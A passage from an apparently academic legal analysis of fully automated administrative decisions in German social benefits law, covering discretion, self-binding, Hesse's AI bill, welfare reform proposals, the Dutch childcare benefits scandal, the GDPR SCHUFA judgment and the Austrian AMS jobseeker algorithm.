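Taxpayers can reach an official more simply than benefit claimants can, because the tax return has a field for facts that they think require an official's attention. Under SGB X, the authority has to decide whether a claimant's statement matters, which it can hardly do unless someone reads it. Sending every free-text entry to an official would be safest, but it would use up some of the time that automation saves. A language model could sort the entries instead, but if it wrongly classed an explanation as irrelevant, that explanation might never reach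 anyone who could correct the mistake.

Busche sees a danger that authorities will overlook such statements, and that the work of establishing the facts will shift to the people affected. The woman with the 600 euros knew that she needed to explain the deposit, but someone who assumes that the jobcentre can recognise a loan repayment may write nothing. The authority must still investigate the facts itself, so a person's failure to explain a deposit does not by itself justify a wrong decision.

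Officials can also check a random sample of cases as a safeguard, which can reveal mistakes that neither the program nor the claimant has noticed. The Fiscal Code provides for such a sample in its rules on risk management systems, which select tax returns for closer examination. According to Birner, the constitutional minimum requirements for these systems include regularly sending randomly chosen cases to officials, using suitable risk criteria and avoiding discrimination. SGB X has no corresponding section. A jobcentre could still check a sample, but section 31a does not expressly require it.

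### What "fully" means

None of the three provisions defines when a decision is fully automated. Busche considers it fully automated if no person handles the case at any step of the procedure. Ludwigs and Velling consider it characteristic of such decisions that the program also collects, evaluates and verifies the facts. In a partly automated procedure, an official typically establishes the facts and a machine then applies the law to them.

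Suppose a clerk types 612 euros from a claimant's paper payslip into the system, and the program does everything else. Under both definitions, the decision is probably only partly automated, although the clerk never considers whether the claimant is entitled to anything. If she had uploaded the payslip herself and the program had read it, the same decision would be fully automated, though the difference would matter little to her.

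A decision still counts as fully automated if the authority notifies the person by hand, for instance by putting the letter in an envelope. Birner also considers it irrelevant whether a person or a machine starts the process. According to Ludwigs and Velling, even an official's intervention in the case itself is compatible with full automation, as long as it leaves the content of the decision unchanged.

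They apply a similar test to diverted cases. If an official looks into the strange deposit, finds it harmless and returns the file to the program, the decision still counts as fully automated. It no longer does if the official's check changes the result so significantly that the file cannot go back to the program.

Taken literally, this test would make the refusal of the start-up allowance a fully automated decision, even though an official approved it after eight seconds, because his click changed nothing in the program's decision. Section 31a probably forbids full automation here because the allowance is discretionary. But Ludwigs and Velling are describing procedures that run without officials unless something unusual happens. This official had the power to reject the recommendation in every case, which is a good reason to classify the procedure as partly automated. The statute does not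 specify whether having a power that he never seriously used counts as handling the case.

The classification affects only part of his duties. The second sentence of section 31a applies whenever an authority uses automatic devices to issue administrative acts. Commentators apply the identical sentence in the VwVfG to both partly and fully automated procedures. If the woman had explained in her application that a supplier would lend her the tools for the workshop, the jobcentre would have had to consider this whether or not an official was involved.

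The duty to exercise discretion also does not depend on whether the procedure counts as fully automated. Even if an official's click keeps the procedure outside the first sentence of section 31a, a jobcentre does not fulfil this duty merely by having the official press a button at the end.

### When an authority automates the wrong case

If a jobcentre lets a program issue a decision that an official should have handled, the decision is still an administrative act, but it could be void or merely unlawful. A void decision has no effect from the start, whereas a merely unlawful one binds the recipient until the authority or a court sets it aside. The recipient of an unlawful decision therefore has to file an objection, normally within a month.

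Under section 40 SGB X, an administrative act is generally void if it has a particularly serious error that is obvious on a sensible view of the circumstances. Wrongful automation will rarely be that obvious, because a reader cannot tell from an unsigned letter whether an official handled the case or whether the law required one to.

Writing about section 35a, Ludwigs and Velling also conclude that such an act is typically unlawful but not void, because partly and fully automated decisions are hard to separate. The same argument applies to section 31a. As an exception, they cite the commentator Hornung, who would treat a decision as void if the breach was especially gross. His example is an authority that automates an obviously unsuitable procedure and therefore issues openly discriminatory decisions.

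Ludwigs and Velling regard a breach of section 35a as a procedural error, which the authority may be able to repair, because the section does not determine the content of a decision. In December 2021, the Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia considered a notice demanding the broadcasting fee, which households pay for public radio and television. The authority had possibly automated the notice without the necessary legal permission, but the court had no serious doubts that the authority's later decision on the objection had repaired any such error.

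Sometimes the error has no consequences even if it is never cured. Under Section 42 SGB X, people cannot have a decision set aside solely because of a procedural error that obviously did not influence the outcome. If a program calculates the monthly payment correctly, the recipient gains little by showing that an official should have looked at it. Ludwigs and Velling apply the parallel rule in the VwVfG to unlawful automation, but another commentator, Stelkens, disagrees.

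Because the start-up allowance is discretionary, a refusal issued by a program without anyone at the jobcentre weighing the woman's circumstances also contains a substantive error. Ludwigs and Velling, following Hornung, treat this failure to exercise discretion as incurable, so the jobcentre cannot repair the original decision by adding better reasons later. If she objects, however, the jobcentre must review whether the refusal was expedient as well as lawful, and can then exercise its discretion for the first time. Martini and Nink argue that under the VwVfG this review of expediency must not be fully automated either.

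She may also have a claim for damages if the program should have diverted her case but did not, and the resulting unlawful delay caused her a loss. The authority must have breached a duty owed to her and been at fault for automating an unsuitable procedure or refusing to divert her case, so the use of automation in the wrong procedure is not enough by itself. If the workshop's landlord withdrew his offer while her application was delayed, she would have to prove that a timely decision would have prevented this.

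### Current uses and section 50b SGB II

The best-documented uses of full automation are outside social benefits. According to Ludwigs and Velling, it began with tax assessment, followed by online vehicle registration. Since June 2020, an agreement between the German states has also permitted fully automated notices about the broadcasting fee. These procedures involve large numbers of similar cases, and the authority often already holds much of the information it needs.

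Ludwigs and Velling give one example for social benefits, adjusting the amount of current benefits in many similar cases. When the standard allowance rises, a program can add the increase to each household's payment without reexamining anyone's circumstances. They do not give the number of such decisions. A large number would not necessarily mean that new claims were being decided automatically, because a single general increase could produce very many automated decisions.

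In 2023, Busche expected full automation to spread to other mass procedures with standardised decisions, and named pensions, child benefit and student grants as obvious candidates. Three years later, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found that German authorities had barely used fully automated systems, which suggests that the legal permission of 2017 was not enough on its own. Authorities also need reliable data and software that can identify the cases it should not decide.

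Section 50b SGB II, in force since 1 July 2026, addresses this technical side. It allows the Federal Employment Agency to test new technologies. The Agency is also supposed to develop its central IT systems so that procedures can run digitally from start to finish as far as possible, and the section expressly lists automating administrative procedures as one of its aims. This gives the Agency a clearer mandate to invest in such systems and test them.

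Jobcentres already had the power to decide without officials under section 31a SGB X. Section 50b does not give them a new one, and the conditions of section 31a still apply. The books of the Social Code on particular benefits can depart from the general procedural rules, but a general aim of automating procedures is hardly clear enough to remove the condition that there must be no reason for an official to handle the case. Automation in section 50b also does not necessarily mean AI, because a fixed-rule program that transfers stored data and calculates the monthly payment automates a procedure too.

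The Agency could therefore test a program that renews the monthly payment for people whose rent, wages and household have not changed, provided the program sends an official the case of anyone who reports something unusual. It could also test software that recommends how to decide on start-up allowances, but section 50b would not allow it to send out refusals without an official involved, even in a trial.

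## Why discretion is kept for people, and how far fixed rules can replace it

Not using such a trial program for refusals makes sense only if an official adds something to a discretionary decision. The finance committee's assumption that discretion requires an act of human will is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a program could choose just as well.

The fuller argument is that parliament cannot foresee every situation, so it leaves authorities a choice. Choosing well in an unforeseen situation takes judgement, which neither rules written in advance nor records of past cases can supply. Because the choice affects someone's life, a person has to be answerable for it. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the next.

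### Facts that parliament did not foresee

When parliament wrote section 44 SGB III, it did not know that a man in a rural district would need a driving licence because his shift starts at 5:30 and the first bus leaves at 6:40. It could have listed the costs that jobcentres must cover. But if the list had included driving licences, jobcentres would have had to pay for some that nobody needed, and if it had left them out, the man would have lost his job. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws are general and some cases do not fit them, so equity corrects the law as the legislator would have done had he known the case.

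But the same freedom lets officials treat like cases differently. Suppose a second man in the same village has an identical job offer, but a different official handles his file. One official pays the 3,200 euros and the other refuses. Both letters may give acceptable reasons, so a court could uphold both, and neither man is likely to hear about the other. A program would have treated them alike. According to Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?*, Bavaria's government made this argument for wider use of AI, which it expects to make some decisions "more efficient, faster and more consistent".

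A program that refused both men would also be consistent, so consistency is only valuable if the rule is decent. Inconsistency between officials is still a serious objection to human discretion. People who defend discretion tend to compare a careful official with a crude program, but they should also compare him with his colleagues.

Parliament also writes "may" to control spending. Jobcentres have a limited budget for integration into work, and they would have to pay everyone who met the conditions if the law gave a right to this support. Where controlling spending is the main purpose, unforeseen facts matter less, and a published rule for sharing out the money could be fairer than hundreds of separate decisions.

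Human decisions also take time. The man needs his licence by December, so even a thoughtful decision in January would be no use to him. The article *Maschinen sollen Papierkram erledigen* reports that the federal digital ministry wants to help understaffed authorities with what one state minister calls a "colleague AI", though the ministry says a person should always make the final decision. The ministry gave the article's publisher no evidence that such programs relieve staff.

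Staff shortages are a better reason to automate the work around a decision than to automate the decision itself. Checking an application for missing pages involves no discretion, and it may well take longer than deciding whether to pay for a driving licence. Officials could spend the time saved on decisions like the one about the licence, but an authority could also use the saving to leave posts empty.

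### Judgement that past cases cannot supply

Rules and statistical models share a weakness, because both are fixed before the case arises. Suppose the woman with the bicycle repair shop went insolvent four years ago, when she neglected her café to care for her dying father. A rule might exclude anyone with an insolvency in the last five years, and a model might lower her score because insolvent founders have failed more often. An official who hears the story can decide that the insolvency is weak evidence of how well she runs a business. The official is then deciding how much a fact should count, given the purpose of the allowance, as well as adding missing information, and perhaps nobody has had to make that decision before.

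Mund (2022) discusses this kind of difference at length in *Das Recht auf menschliche Entscheidung*, including the capacity for reflection and an algorithm's dependence on its data, which might well not include the father's illness.

Another problem with records of past decisions is that a model trained on them learns officials' habits. If officials seldom funded applicants over 50, the model will give such applicants low scores. These scores accurately describe past practice but don't justify continuing it.

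Busche accepts much of this but draws a narrower conclusion. He argues that an authority may in principle automate even discretionary decisions, and that automation becomes unlawful only when the authority may have to consider special circumstances of the individual case. Many discretionary decisions are routine. If a jobseeker asks for 19 euros for a train ticket to an interview, the jobcentre has discretion over whether to pay from the placement budget, but an official seems to have little to weigh.

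This is a good argument for automating the train ticket decision, at least if the program grants the payment. Refusals are harder to automate because almost any of them may involve special circumstances, which the program has to detect itself, as it does in bound decisions under section 31a SGB X. Busche's test therefore probably allows less automation than it first seems to, and works best for small payments that a program grants in full.

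Busche also thought in 2023 that weighing an individual case was beyond machines, but he saw large language models as a sign that this might change. These models have improved a great deal since. A current model can read the woman's account of her insolvency, recognise why it matters and draft a sensible paragraph about it. The claim that machines cannot deal with unforeseen facts is therefore a weak reason to reserve discretion for people, because it could become false. A good paragraph does not establish that the model is reliable across thousands of unusual cases, or determine who is responsible if it is wrong.

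### Someone who answers for the decision

Article 1 of the Basic Law protects human dignity, which German constitutional lawyers take to mean that the state must not treat a person as a mere object. On this view, a claimant should be able to explain why she fell behind with her rent to someone who can understand what that means. Mund describes the guarantor of human freedom as a person who listens, takes responsibility and gives reasons in human words.

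Democratic accountability also calls for people to make these choices. Under Article 20, all state authority comes from the people. Voters elect a parliament, which makes the laws and controls the government, and the officials below the government follow the law and their superiors' instructions. A member of parliament who wants to know why a jobcentre refuses so many start-up allowances can follow this chain down to the officials who refused them. If a program made the choices, there would be no official at the end of the chain who could explain them under questioning or be dismissed.

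Supporters of automation can answer that a human presence guarantees none of this. The official who clicked "approve" after eight seconds did not listen to anyone. Some claimants would also rather fill in a form than explain their debts to a stranger, and they may find the form more respectful. Automation also does not remove responsibility, because the authority has to answer for every decision it issues, including automated ones. A minister who approves one rule for 100,000 cases might even be easier to hold to account than hundreds of officials whose choices nobody compares.

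That reply works well for a fixed-rule program, because parliament can read the rule and demand another if it dislikes it. It works less well for a statistical model, because the developers chose the training data and the learning procedure, but no minister chose the weight that the model gives to a four-year-old insolvency. With a language model, nobody may be able to state in advance what the rule is. The accountability objection is therefore strongest against the kinds of software that come closest to imitating human judgement.

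It also matters whether the person answerable for a decision can change it, because someone who only signs the decision letters can do no more for the claimant than apologise.

### What the Basic Law requires

The Basic Law does not expressly give anyone a right to a human decision. Bremen's state constitution, which Mund includes in her survey of existing protection, comes closer because it ranks human beings above technology and machines. But it is hard to derive from that sentence whether a human must make a particular administrative decision, such as one on a driving licence.

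Mund argues that the right nevertheless follows from the Basic Law. She derives it from the procedural side of the fundamental rights and from basic principles of the state, and examines in particular the rule that authorities are bound by law and the guarantee of a fair procedure. She concludes that in a few cases it is enough that a court can review the decision. In most cases, a human official must decide, or people must at least review a fully automated decision, either because the system has referred it to them or because the person affected has asked. She also welcomes automation in principle, because it can make the application of the law more efficient and more equal.

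Even a defender of the right therefore accepts that a machine may sometimes decide first. The disagreement is about when a person must get involved and whether the claimant has to ask for this.

Two judgments of the Federal Constitutional Court on basic income support imply that where someone's subsistence is at stake, the law must allow for unusual cases. On 9 February 2010, the court held that parliament may cover typical needs with a fixed monthly amount, but must provide an additional claim for special needs that are recurring and unavoidable. On 5 November 2019, it held that the law must not force jobcentres to cut the benefit by 30 per cent where this would cause exceptional hardship. Neither case was about software, and the court did not have to consider whether a person or a machine should recognise the hardship.

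The opposing view is that the Basic Law requires only a lawful decision that courts can review. This is convincing for bound decisions, because the claimant can have a judge decide every point anew.

Discretionary decisions are different because a court reviews them only for legal error. Suppose a program refuses the start-up allowance and gives lawful reasons, and another program confirms the refusal when the woman objects. If the court found no legal error, it would have to accept the refusal, even though no person with the power to choose had asked whether it was sensible. An official who decides on the objection could ask this, but only for people who object, and some of those most in need of help will not.

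The Basic Law probably allows authorities to automate the initial decision in some discretionary cases. But it seems to require that unusual circumstances can change the outcome, and that the claimant can reach a person who is free to choose differently before the decision becomes final. It is much less certain whether that person must review the case without being asked. The argument for requiring such a review is stronger when a refusal affects the claimant's means of subsistence than when it concerns a permit for a street festival.

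Some legislatures already rely on the more permissive view. Austria's parliament has voted to allow fully automated decisions even where there is discretion, according to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*. In Bavaria, the two governing parties passed an act meant to let authorities use AI to make discretionary decisions. The government gave simple building permits, event permits and vehicle registration as examples, but did not say where or when authorities would start.

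Antenne Bayern also reports that the Green politician Johannes Becher called the act a blank cheque and wanted people to keep deciding cases that need a delicate touch. He thought that pointing people to the courts would lead to more administrative lawsuits. Florian Herrmann, who heads the state chancellery, replied that doubting AI today was like opposing e-mail in public offices 30 years ago. E-mail is a poor comparison because it only transmits a decision that somebody has already made.

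### Guidelines and self-binding

An authority can make its discretion more predictable without a new statute by issuing internal guidelines on how officials should normally use it. For example, a jobcentre might instruct its staff to pay up to 2,500 euros for a car licence if the jobseeker has a written offer of a permanent job and no bus reaches the workplace on time.

Such a guideline binds only the officials at first, but it comes to affect claimants through the equality guarantee in Article 3 of the Basic Law. Once the jobcentre has paid 30 people under the guideline, the thirty-first can demand the same treatment unless her case differs in a relevant way. German lawyers call this self-binding (Selbstbindung). It partly answers the complaint that another official might have decided differently, and it does not require automation.

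It also makes discretion look programmable, because a fixed-rule program can check the offer, the bus timetable and the ceiling. Mund discusses both bound decisions and consistent discretion, whether it comes from guidelines or self-binding, as situations that leave no room for evaluation when choosing the outcome. Ludwigs and Velling likewise allow full automation where general guidelines have removed the choice.

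A program would have to respect several legal limits on self-binding. Nobody can demand that an authority repeat an unlawful practice, so 30 wrongful payments do not entitle the next applicant to one. The authority may also change a lawful practice for the future if it has a good reason, such as a smaller budget. And it must depart from the guideline when a case is unusual. If the man's driving school charges 3,200 euros because it is the only one within 40 kilometres, an official has to consider whether the 2,500-euro ceiling still makes sense for him. An official who refuses the extra 700 euros merely because of the ceiling fails to exercise discretion.

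A program applies a ceiling without that consideration. The jobcentre can avoid this problem by letting the program approve requests below the ceiling and sending all others to officials. The result would be close to what Busche considers lawful, and claimants with ordinary cases would get their money sooner. Officials would still exercise discretion in the cases sent to them.

Statistical models fit this legal framework less well. Self-binding depends on whether two cases are alike in the respects that matter for the purpose of the benefit. A model treats cases as alike when their recorded features are similar, and these may include age or postcode. Changing a guideline also requires someone to write down the new number, whereas a model's recommendations may shift when developers retrain it on newer files, without anyone at the jobcentre having decided to change the practice or being able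 to give a reason for it.

### Hesse's exception for settled practice

A bill in Hesse would make self-binding a legal basis for full automation. The Green group in the state parliament (Fraktion BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN) introduced the bill, the *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung (HKIVerwG)*, in May 2025. The last documented step is a public hearing on 6 November 2025 (record in Hessischer Landtag, 2025). The invited experts included the data protection commissioners of Hesse and Rhineland-Palatinate. Authorities cannot rely on the bill as law because it is still a proposal.

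Section 6 of the bill would allow authorities to issue administrative acts entirely by automatic devices and AI systems. It would exclude discretionary decisions unless a settled decision practice binds the discretion. The bill defines such a practice as a settled administrative practice that ties the authority to a particular decision in uniform cases.

A slide presentation, NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2025), summarises the condition as settled "discretionary practice" (Ermessenspraxis), but the bill uses the term "decision practice" (Entscheidungspraxis). The difference could matter if, for example, a town has refused every hardship application from small clubs for six years because its officials wrongly believed they had no choice. The town has a settled decision practice but has never exercised discretion. Under the general rules on self-binding, such a practice is not binding, and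 a court should read the bill the same way. The bill's wording alone does not make this clear, and a program built from the town's records would show only six years of refusals.

The definition also depends on the word "uniform". An authority can use the exception only for cases that resemble the earlier ones. Somebody or something has to establish that they do, and the bill leaves this to the authority. Section 6 of the bill does not mention margins of assessment, although section 35a VwVfG excludes them from full automation along with discretion. Section 10 mentions both in requiring an act of parliament before authorities may extend the use of AI to more of these decisions. Read literally, section 6 would already let a machine make decisions that involve a margin of assessment.

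The Kompetenzzentrum Öffentliche IT, a research centre, commented on the bill and praised its balance between automation and the rule of law. It said full automation is possible where the facts leave no discretion. This is a cautious reading, and it matches the bill only if a settled practice has really removed all discretion.

Within a month of a fully automated decision, people could file a free "AI complaint" (KI-Rüge) demanding that a human review it. If the decision was an administrative act, it would then be treated as never having been notified. Only a person could issue a new one, and that person would also have to check the information that software had prepared. People would have the same right when an official had based a decision on a high-risk or profiling system. This is close to the human review on request that Mund has in mind.

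According to a written statement on the bill published by the Hessischer Landtag (2025), authorities need employees with enough expertise to review a decision promptly, so that complaints do not fail for lack of staff. An authority that automates because it lacks staff may struggle to provide these employees.

For most benefit claimants, the bill would change nothing. Under section 1, it would apply to public administration in Hesse only so far as no other statute provides otherwise. SGB X, a federal statute with its own provision on fully automated decisions, applies when jobcentres and social welfare offices in Hesse decide under the Social Code. A Hessian jobcentre could therefore not rely on its settled practice on start-up allowances to avoid section 31a SGB X. Because other statutes take precedence, the bill does not raise the constitutional question of whether a state could depart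 from federal social procedure at all. The bill could, however, apply to a town that subsidises sports clubs under state law.

### Laws that leave less to assess

Parliament can go further than any guideline by rewriting the benefit so that there is less to assess. This was one of the main ideas of a commission on welfare state reform that the federal government set up in September 2025. The commission, made up of representatives of federal ministries, states and local authority associations, consulted more than 90 experts. The labour ministry (BMAS) published the commission's 26 recommendations in January 2026 as *Empfehlungen der Kommission zur Sozialstaatsreform*.

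In Recommendation 23, the commission said that authorities should automate purely rule-bound processes, which involve no discretion or margin of assessment, as far as possible and make more use of what the law already allows. For discretionary decisions, AI should support officials, but the decisions should remain "in human hands". The commission thus kept the human reservation while Bavaria was moving away from it.

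The commission's two categories leave out the cases in between. Whether someone was grossly negligent in not noticing an overpayment is not a matter of discretion, but it is not purely rule-bound either. The commission did not say whether such decisions should be automated.

The same recommendation mentions the four-eyes principle, under which at least two people check a case. Restrictions on it were already under way, and the commission wanted the government to examine further exceptions. These may be sensible for routine payments, but in discretionary cases they could leave one official alone with an AI system's recommendation, even though a human would technically still make the decision.

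In Recommendation 8, the commission argued that social law needs more flat rates and fewer exact calculations if it is to be simple and suitable for digital administration, even for benefits that secure subsistence. Claimants would often keep receipts instead of submitting them, and authorities would check samples. For people who live with close relatives outside the benefit system, the authority would recognise a standard amount for heating instead of the actual cost. It could also accept moving costs up to a set amount without proof.

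Most of these changes remove questions of fact without reducing officials' discretion. Working out a son's share of the heating bill in his mother's house is tedious, but it gives the official no choice of outcome. Flat rates would therefore mainly increase the number of cases a program can safely decide, and officials would still face about as many difficult choices about start-up allowances and driving licences.

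Setting a flat rate means deciding who bears the difference between the rate and the actual cost. If the son's real share is 110 euros a month and the flat rate is 75, he has to find 35 euros from money meant for food and clothes. If the rate is 120 euros, his share is covered and the state pays 10 euros too much. The commission insisted that flat rates must always secure a dignified minimum, and that any extra spending should be in proportion to the expected administrative savings. For some households, these aims will conflict. The constitutional judgment of 2010 suggests that the law must then let those households claim more, which means someone has to examine individual cases again.

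The commission also wants to make statutes machine-readable. It recommends that the government test Rulemapping, a method that sets out a provision as a logical structure, on suitable bills during this parliamentary term. In the long run, it wants social law to exist in digital form as "law as code". Encoding could force drafters to notice contradictions and unclear terms early, but it could also tempt them to drop whatever is hard to encode. The commission itself proposed abolishing the assistance with old-age provision in section 33 SGB XII, which it described as laborious, largely irrelevant in practice and not suitable for digital administration. The first two reasons may be good, but in the third the commission uses a shortcoming of the software as an argument against the benefit.

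The commission wanted to merge basic income support, social assistance, housing benefit and the child supplement into one system. In a dissenting note printed in the report, the association of German cities, the Deutscher Städtetag, suggested examining whether a separate system ahead of subsistence benefits could use digitalisation and flat rates much sooner. This idea has some merit, because a flat rate that is slightly too low does less harm to a family with wages than to one with no other income.

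A draft law now takes up part of the programme. The Rhein-Zeitung reported on 17 November 2026 that the new social affairs minister, Alexander Schweitzer, had drawn up a 163-page draft on simplifying social law. The government was still coordinating the draft internally, and the cabinet had yet to approve it. Deutschlandfunk's *Sozialleistungen sollen künftig unkomplizierter an Bedürftige fließen* (2026) reported the same status a day later. If the cabinet approves the draft, parliament must still pass it before it becomes law.

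Several of its provisions would help claimants and authorities alike:

- For school outings and class trips costing up to 200 euros, plausible statements and information the authority already has would be enough. Families would keep receipts for two years in case of a sample check. This would start on 1 August 2027 as a trial until mid-2030.
- People whose pension is too small to live on would normally reapply for basic income support every two years instead of every year.
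- Social welfare offices would no longer reclaim overpayments of up to 50 euros. Jobcentres already have such a limit.

Under another, harsher provision, children and other relatives who cannot work would generally lose their benefits after six weeks abroad. At present, the authority first has to find out whether the person still belongs to the household, which the draft describes as very laborious in individual cases. A fixed limit would spare officials this work, and a program could apply it using two dates.

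But the investigation that the draft would abolish is also how an official learns why someone is away. Suppose a nine-year-old visits her grandparents, breaks her leg and spends the seventh week of her absence in a hospital abroad. She still belongs to her mother's household in every ordinary sense, and the rent at home has not fallen. If the final text contains no exception, the jobcentre would have to stop her benefit, whether an official or a program made the decision.

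### When the law leaves no room for hardship

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much damage a rule without exceptions can do. The tax administration paid working parents an allowance in advance and settled the final amount after the end of the year. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their whole share, the administration often treated them as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole allowance.

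For example, a mother who received 12,000 euros, should have contributed 1,500 and could document only 1,100 was 400 euros short, but under this all-or-nothing approach she owed the full 12,000. Tens of thousands of parents got into similar difficulties, and many were left with debts they had no prospect of repaying.

Under the statute, a recipient owed a reclaimed amount in full. For years, the administration read the rules as leaving it no choice, and the highest court for these disputes, a division of the Council of State, agreed. On 23 October 2019, the court reversed its position and held that the administration could set the allowance in proportion to what parents had actually paid and had to weigh their interests before recovering money. Parliament had not amended the wording in the meantime, so the law had arguably always allowed for hardship, and officials and judges had failed to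 see it.

In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee criticised the administration and ministers. It also criticised parliament for passing such a rigid law and the courts for upholding its harsh application. The government resigned in January 2021.

A risk model helped select applications for closer checks. It used the lack of Dutch nationality as an indicator, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory. The model influenced which parents were checked more closely, but the claims were ruinously large because of the legal rule and how people interpreted it.

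The scandal therefore supports neither side well. Requiring a human to decide would not have saved the mother with the missing 400 euros, because officials did handle these cases and thought the law left them no choice. Nor does the affair support leaving such rules to machines, which would have applied the same reading faster. An official's judgement helps only if the law leaves room for it and the organisation acts on it. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the administration, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

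German recovery law is milder, since the woman whose wages the jobcentre recorded incorrectly would at worst have to repay the 2,000 euros she was overpaid. Section 44 SGB II allows the jobcentre to waive even that debt if collecting it would be inequitable in the individual case. A program can apply the 50-euro limit on its own, but it could decide to waive her debt only if someone had first settled what "inequitable" means for a woman in her situation.

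## When preparation counts as the decision under EU data protection law

When an official has to judge whether collecting a debt would be "inequitable", a program may already have recommended an answer. German procedural law treats that recommendation as preparation, but under the GDPR it can itself count as a decision. The authority then needs a law that permits such a decision, even if an official approves the letter to the debtor.

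### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22 GDPR applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Automated processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, reliability or performance at work.

The condition about effects is usually easy to meet in benefit cases. A refusal of the start-up allowance is an administrative act, so it has legal effects by definition. The alternative, a "similarly significant" effect, matters when an authority does something important without a formal decision, such as putting a jobseeker in a group that receives less support.

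The word "solely" is harder to interpret. If it meant that no person took part at any point, an authority could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click to approve each automated result. The GDPR does not define "decision" either, so it is unclear which step in a procedure counts as the decision.

A decision that meets all the conditions is forbidden unless it is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Jobcentres can hardly rely on contract or consent, because granting basic income support involves no contract and someone who needs the money for food is not really free to refuse consent. They therefore need an EU or national law that permits the decision and contains suitable measures to protect the person's rights. If the decision uses health data, as decisions about fitness for work often do, Article 22 sets additional limits.

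Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or only a right that people had to invoke. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) concludes that the SCHUFA judgment settled the question: Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions. A claimant is therefore protected even if she never learns that a program scored her.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts, and sells the scores to banks and shops. After a bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weighting of the data secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

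After Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act against SCHUFA, OQ went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, whether the score could itself be the automated decision. The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, that it could, provided that the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Two weeks later, Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, quoted the reasoning at length in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023).

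The CJEU read "decision" broadly and concluded that the result of a calculation could count as one, because the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, mention "measures" that affect a person. Producing the score was profiling, so the decision was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

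On this reasoning, the conditions apply to the score and not to the bank's refusal. Because a computer calculates every score, the "solely automated" condition now excludes few cases, and a score still meets it if a bank employee opens the file afterwards. The main question is how far the score influenced the employee. A benefits office will find this much more awkward to answer than whether an official took part.

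The CJEU also wanted to close a gap that would have left people refused a loan with no one to explain their score. If the score had counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind it, because the GDPR's special right to that information depends on an automated decision. The bank might have had to explain it, but would generally not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

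The CJEU did not define "draws strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of what the Wiesbaden court had found about banks' behaviour. It is therefore unclear whether a score would still count as a decision if banks refused 70 per cent of applicants with a low score, or if they examined every file carefully and still refused nearly all of these applicants. The CJEU also left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether the German rule on credit scoring, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, was a valid exception, which the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted.

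### When one authority both scores and decides

SCHUFA calculated the score and someone else used it. A cautious lawyer could argue that the judgment does not apply to a jobcentre that does both, because the CJEU answered a question about a "third party" and explained the gap in protection by the involvement of three parties. Where one authority runs the program and decides the claim, the claimant knows whom to ask, and a court can examine the final decision directly. If the official merely clicked to accept the recommendation, the court can treat the final decision as solely automated without also having to call the recommendation a decision.

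This argument has some force, but it makes the outcome depend on how an authority organises its work. It doesn't help the woman with the bicycle repair shop that the jobcentre bought the program and runs it itself, because the official who refuses her allowance may know as little about how the model weights its inputs as the bank employee did.

The set-up in Germany may also resemble the one in SCHUFA. If the Federal Employment Agency, which develops the central IT systems, calculated a score in Nuremberg for an official in a rural jobcentre, the body that understood the score would again be separate from the one that acted on it.

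In a case about jobseekers, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof applied the SCHUFA reasoning to a single authority. It kept the CJEU's phrase about a third party, although there was none, and did not discuss the difference. *Automated Administrative Decisions* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) also connects the two cases. The CJEU's own judgment does not establish that the reasoning extends to a single authority, but the extension seems right, because an authority could otherwise escape the prohibition by formally separating a calculation from the approval that follows it.

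### The Austrian jobseeker classification

In 2016, the Austrian public employment service (Arbeitsmarktservice, AMS) began developing a system officially called AMAS and widely known as the AMS algorithm. It used a jobseeker's data to calculate the probability that they would be in work for a certain number of days within a certain period.

The AMS algorithm used ten inputs: age group, gender, nationality group, education, health impairment, care responsibilities, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market and how long the person had been registered with the AMS. Education had only three levels, according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press account that quotes from the latest ruling in the case. Motivation, addiction, debts and housing were not among the inputs.

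The result placed each jobseeker in one of three groups:

| Estimated chances | What the AMS offered |
|---|---|
| High | Mainly quick placement in a job |
| Medium | Intensive support, with access to all services |
| Low | 90 to 95 per cent of the support measures, without expensive specialised training |

The low group kept most of its support, but losing the rest could matter a great deal to an individual. Suppose a 54-year-old machine operator with a back injury could return to work only after an expensive technical course. The model might well put him in the low group because of his age and health, which would exclude him from the one measure that would have improved his chances.

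Advisers had the final say. They were supposed to use the estimate as the starting point for discussing the jobseeker's strengths and obstacles, and then settle on a plan for support. If the jobseeker disagreed with the adviser's assessment, the adviser had to record this in the agreement between them.

#### The ban and the first two rulings

The AMS planned to make the system compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from that date unless a suitable legal basis existed by then. It considered the existing statute too general for profiling, which created new information about people. It also saw a breach of Article 22, because only internal guidelines gave advisers the final decision and it thought outsiders could not enforce them. The authority could not rule out that some advisers would rely on the score alone, and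 in the court proceedings it pointed out that shorter consultations made this more likely.

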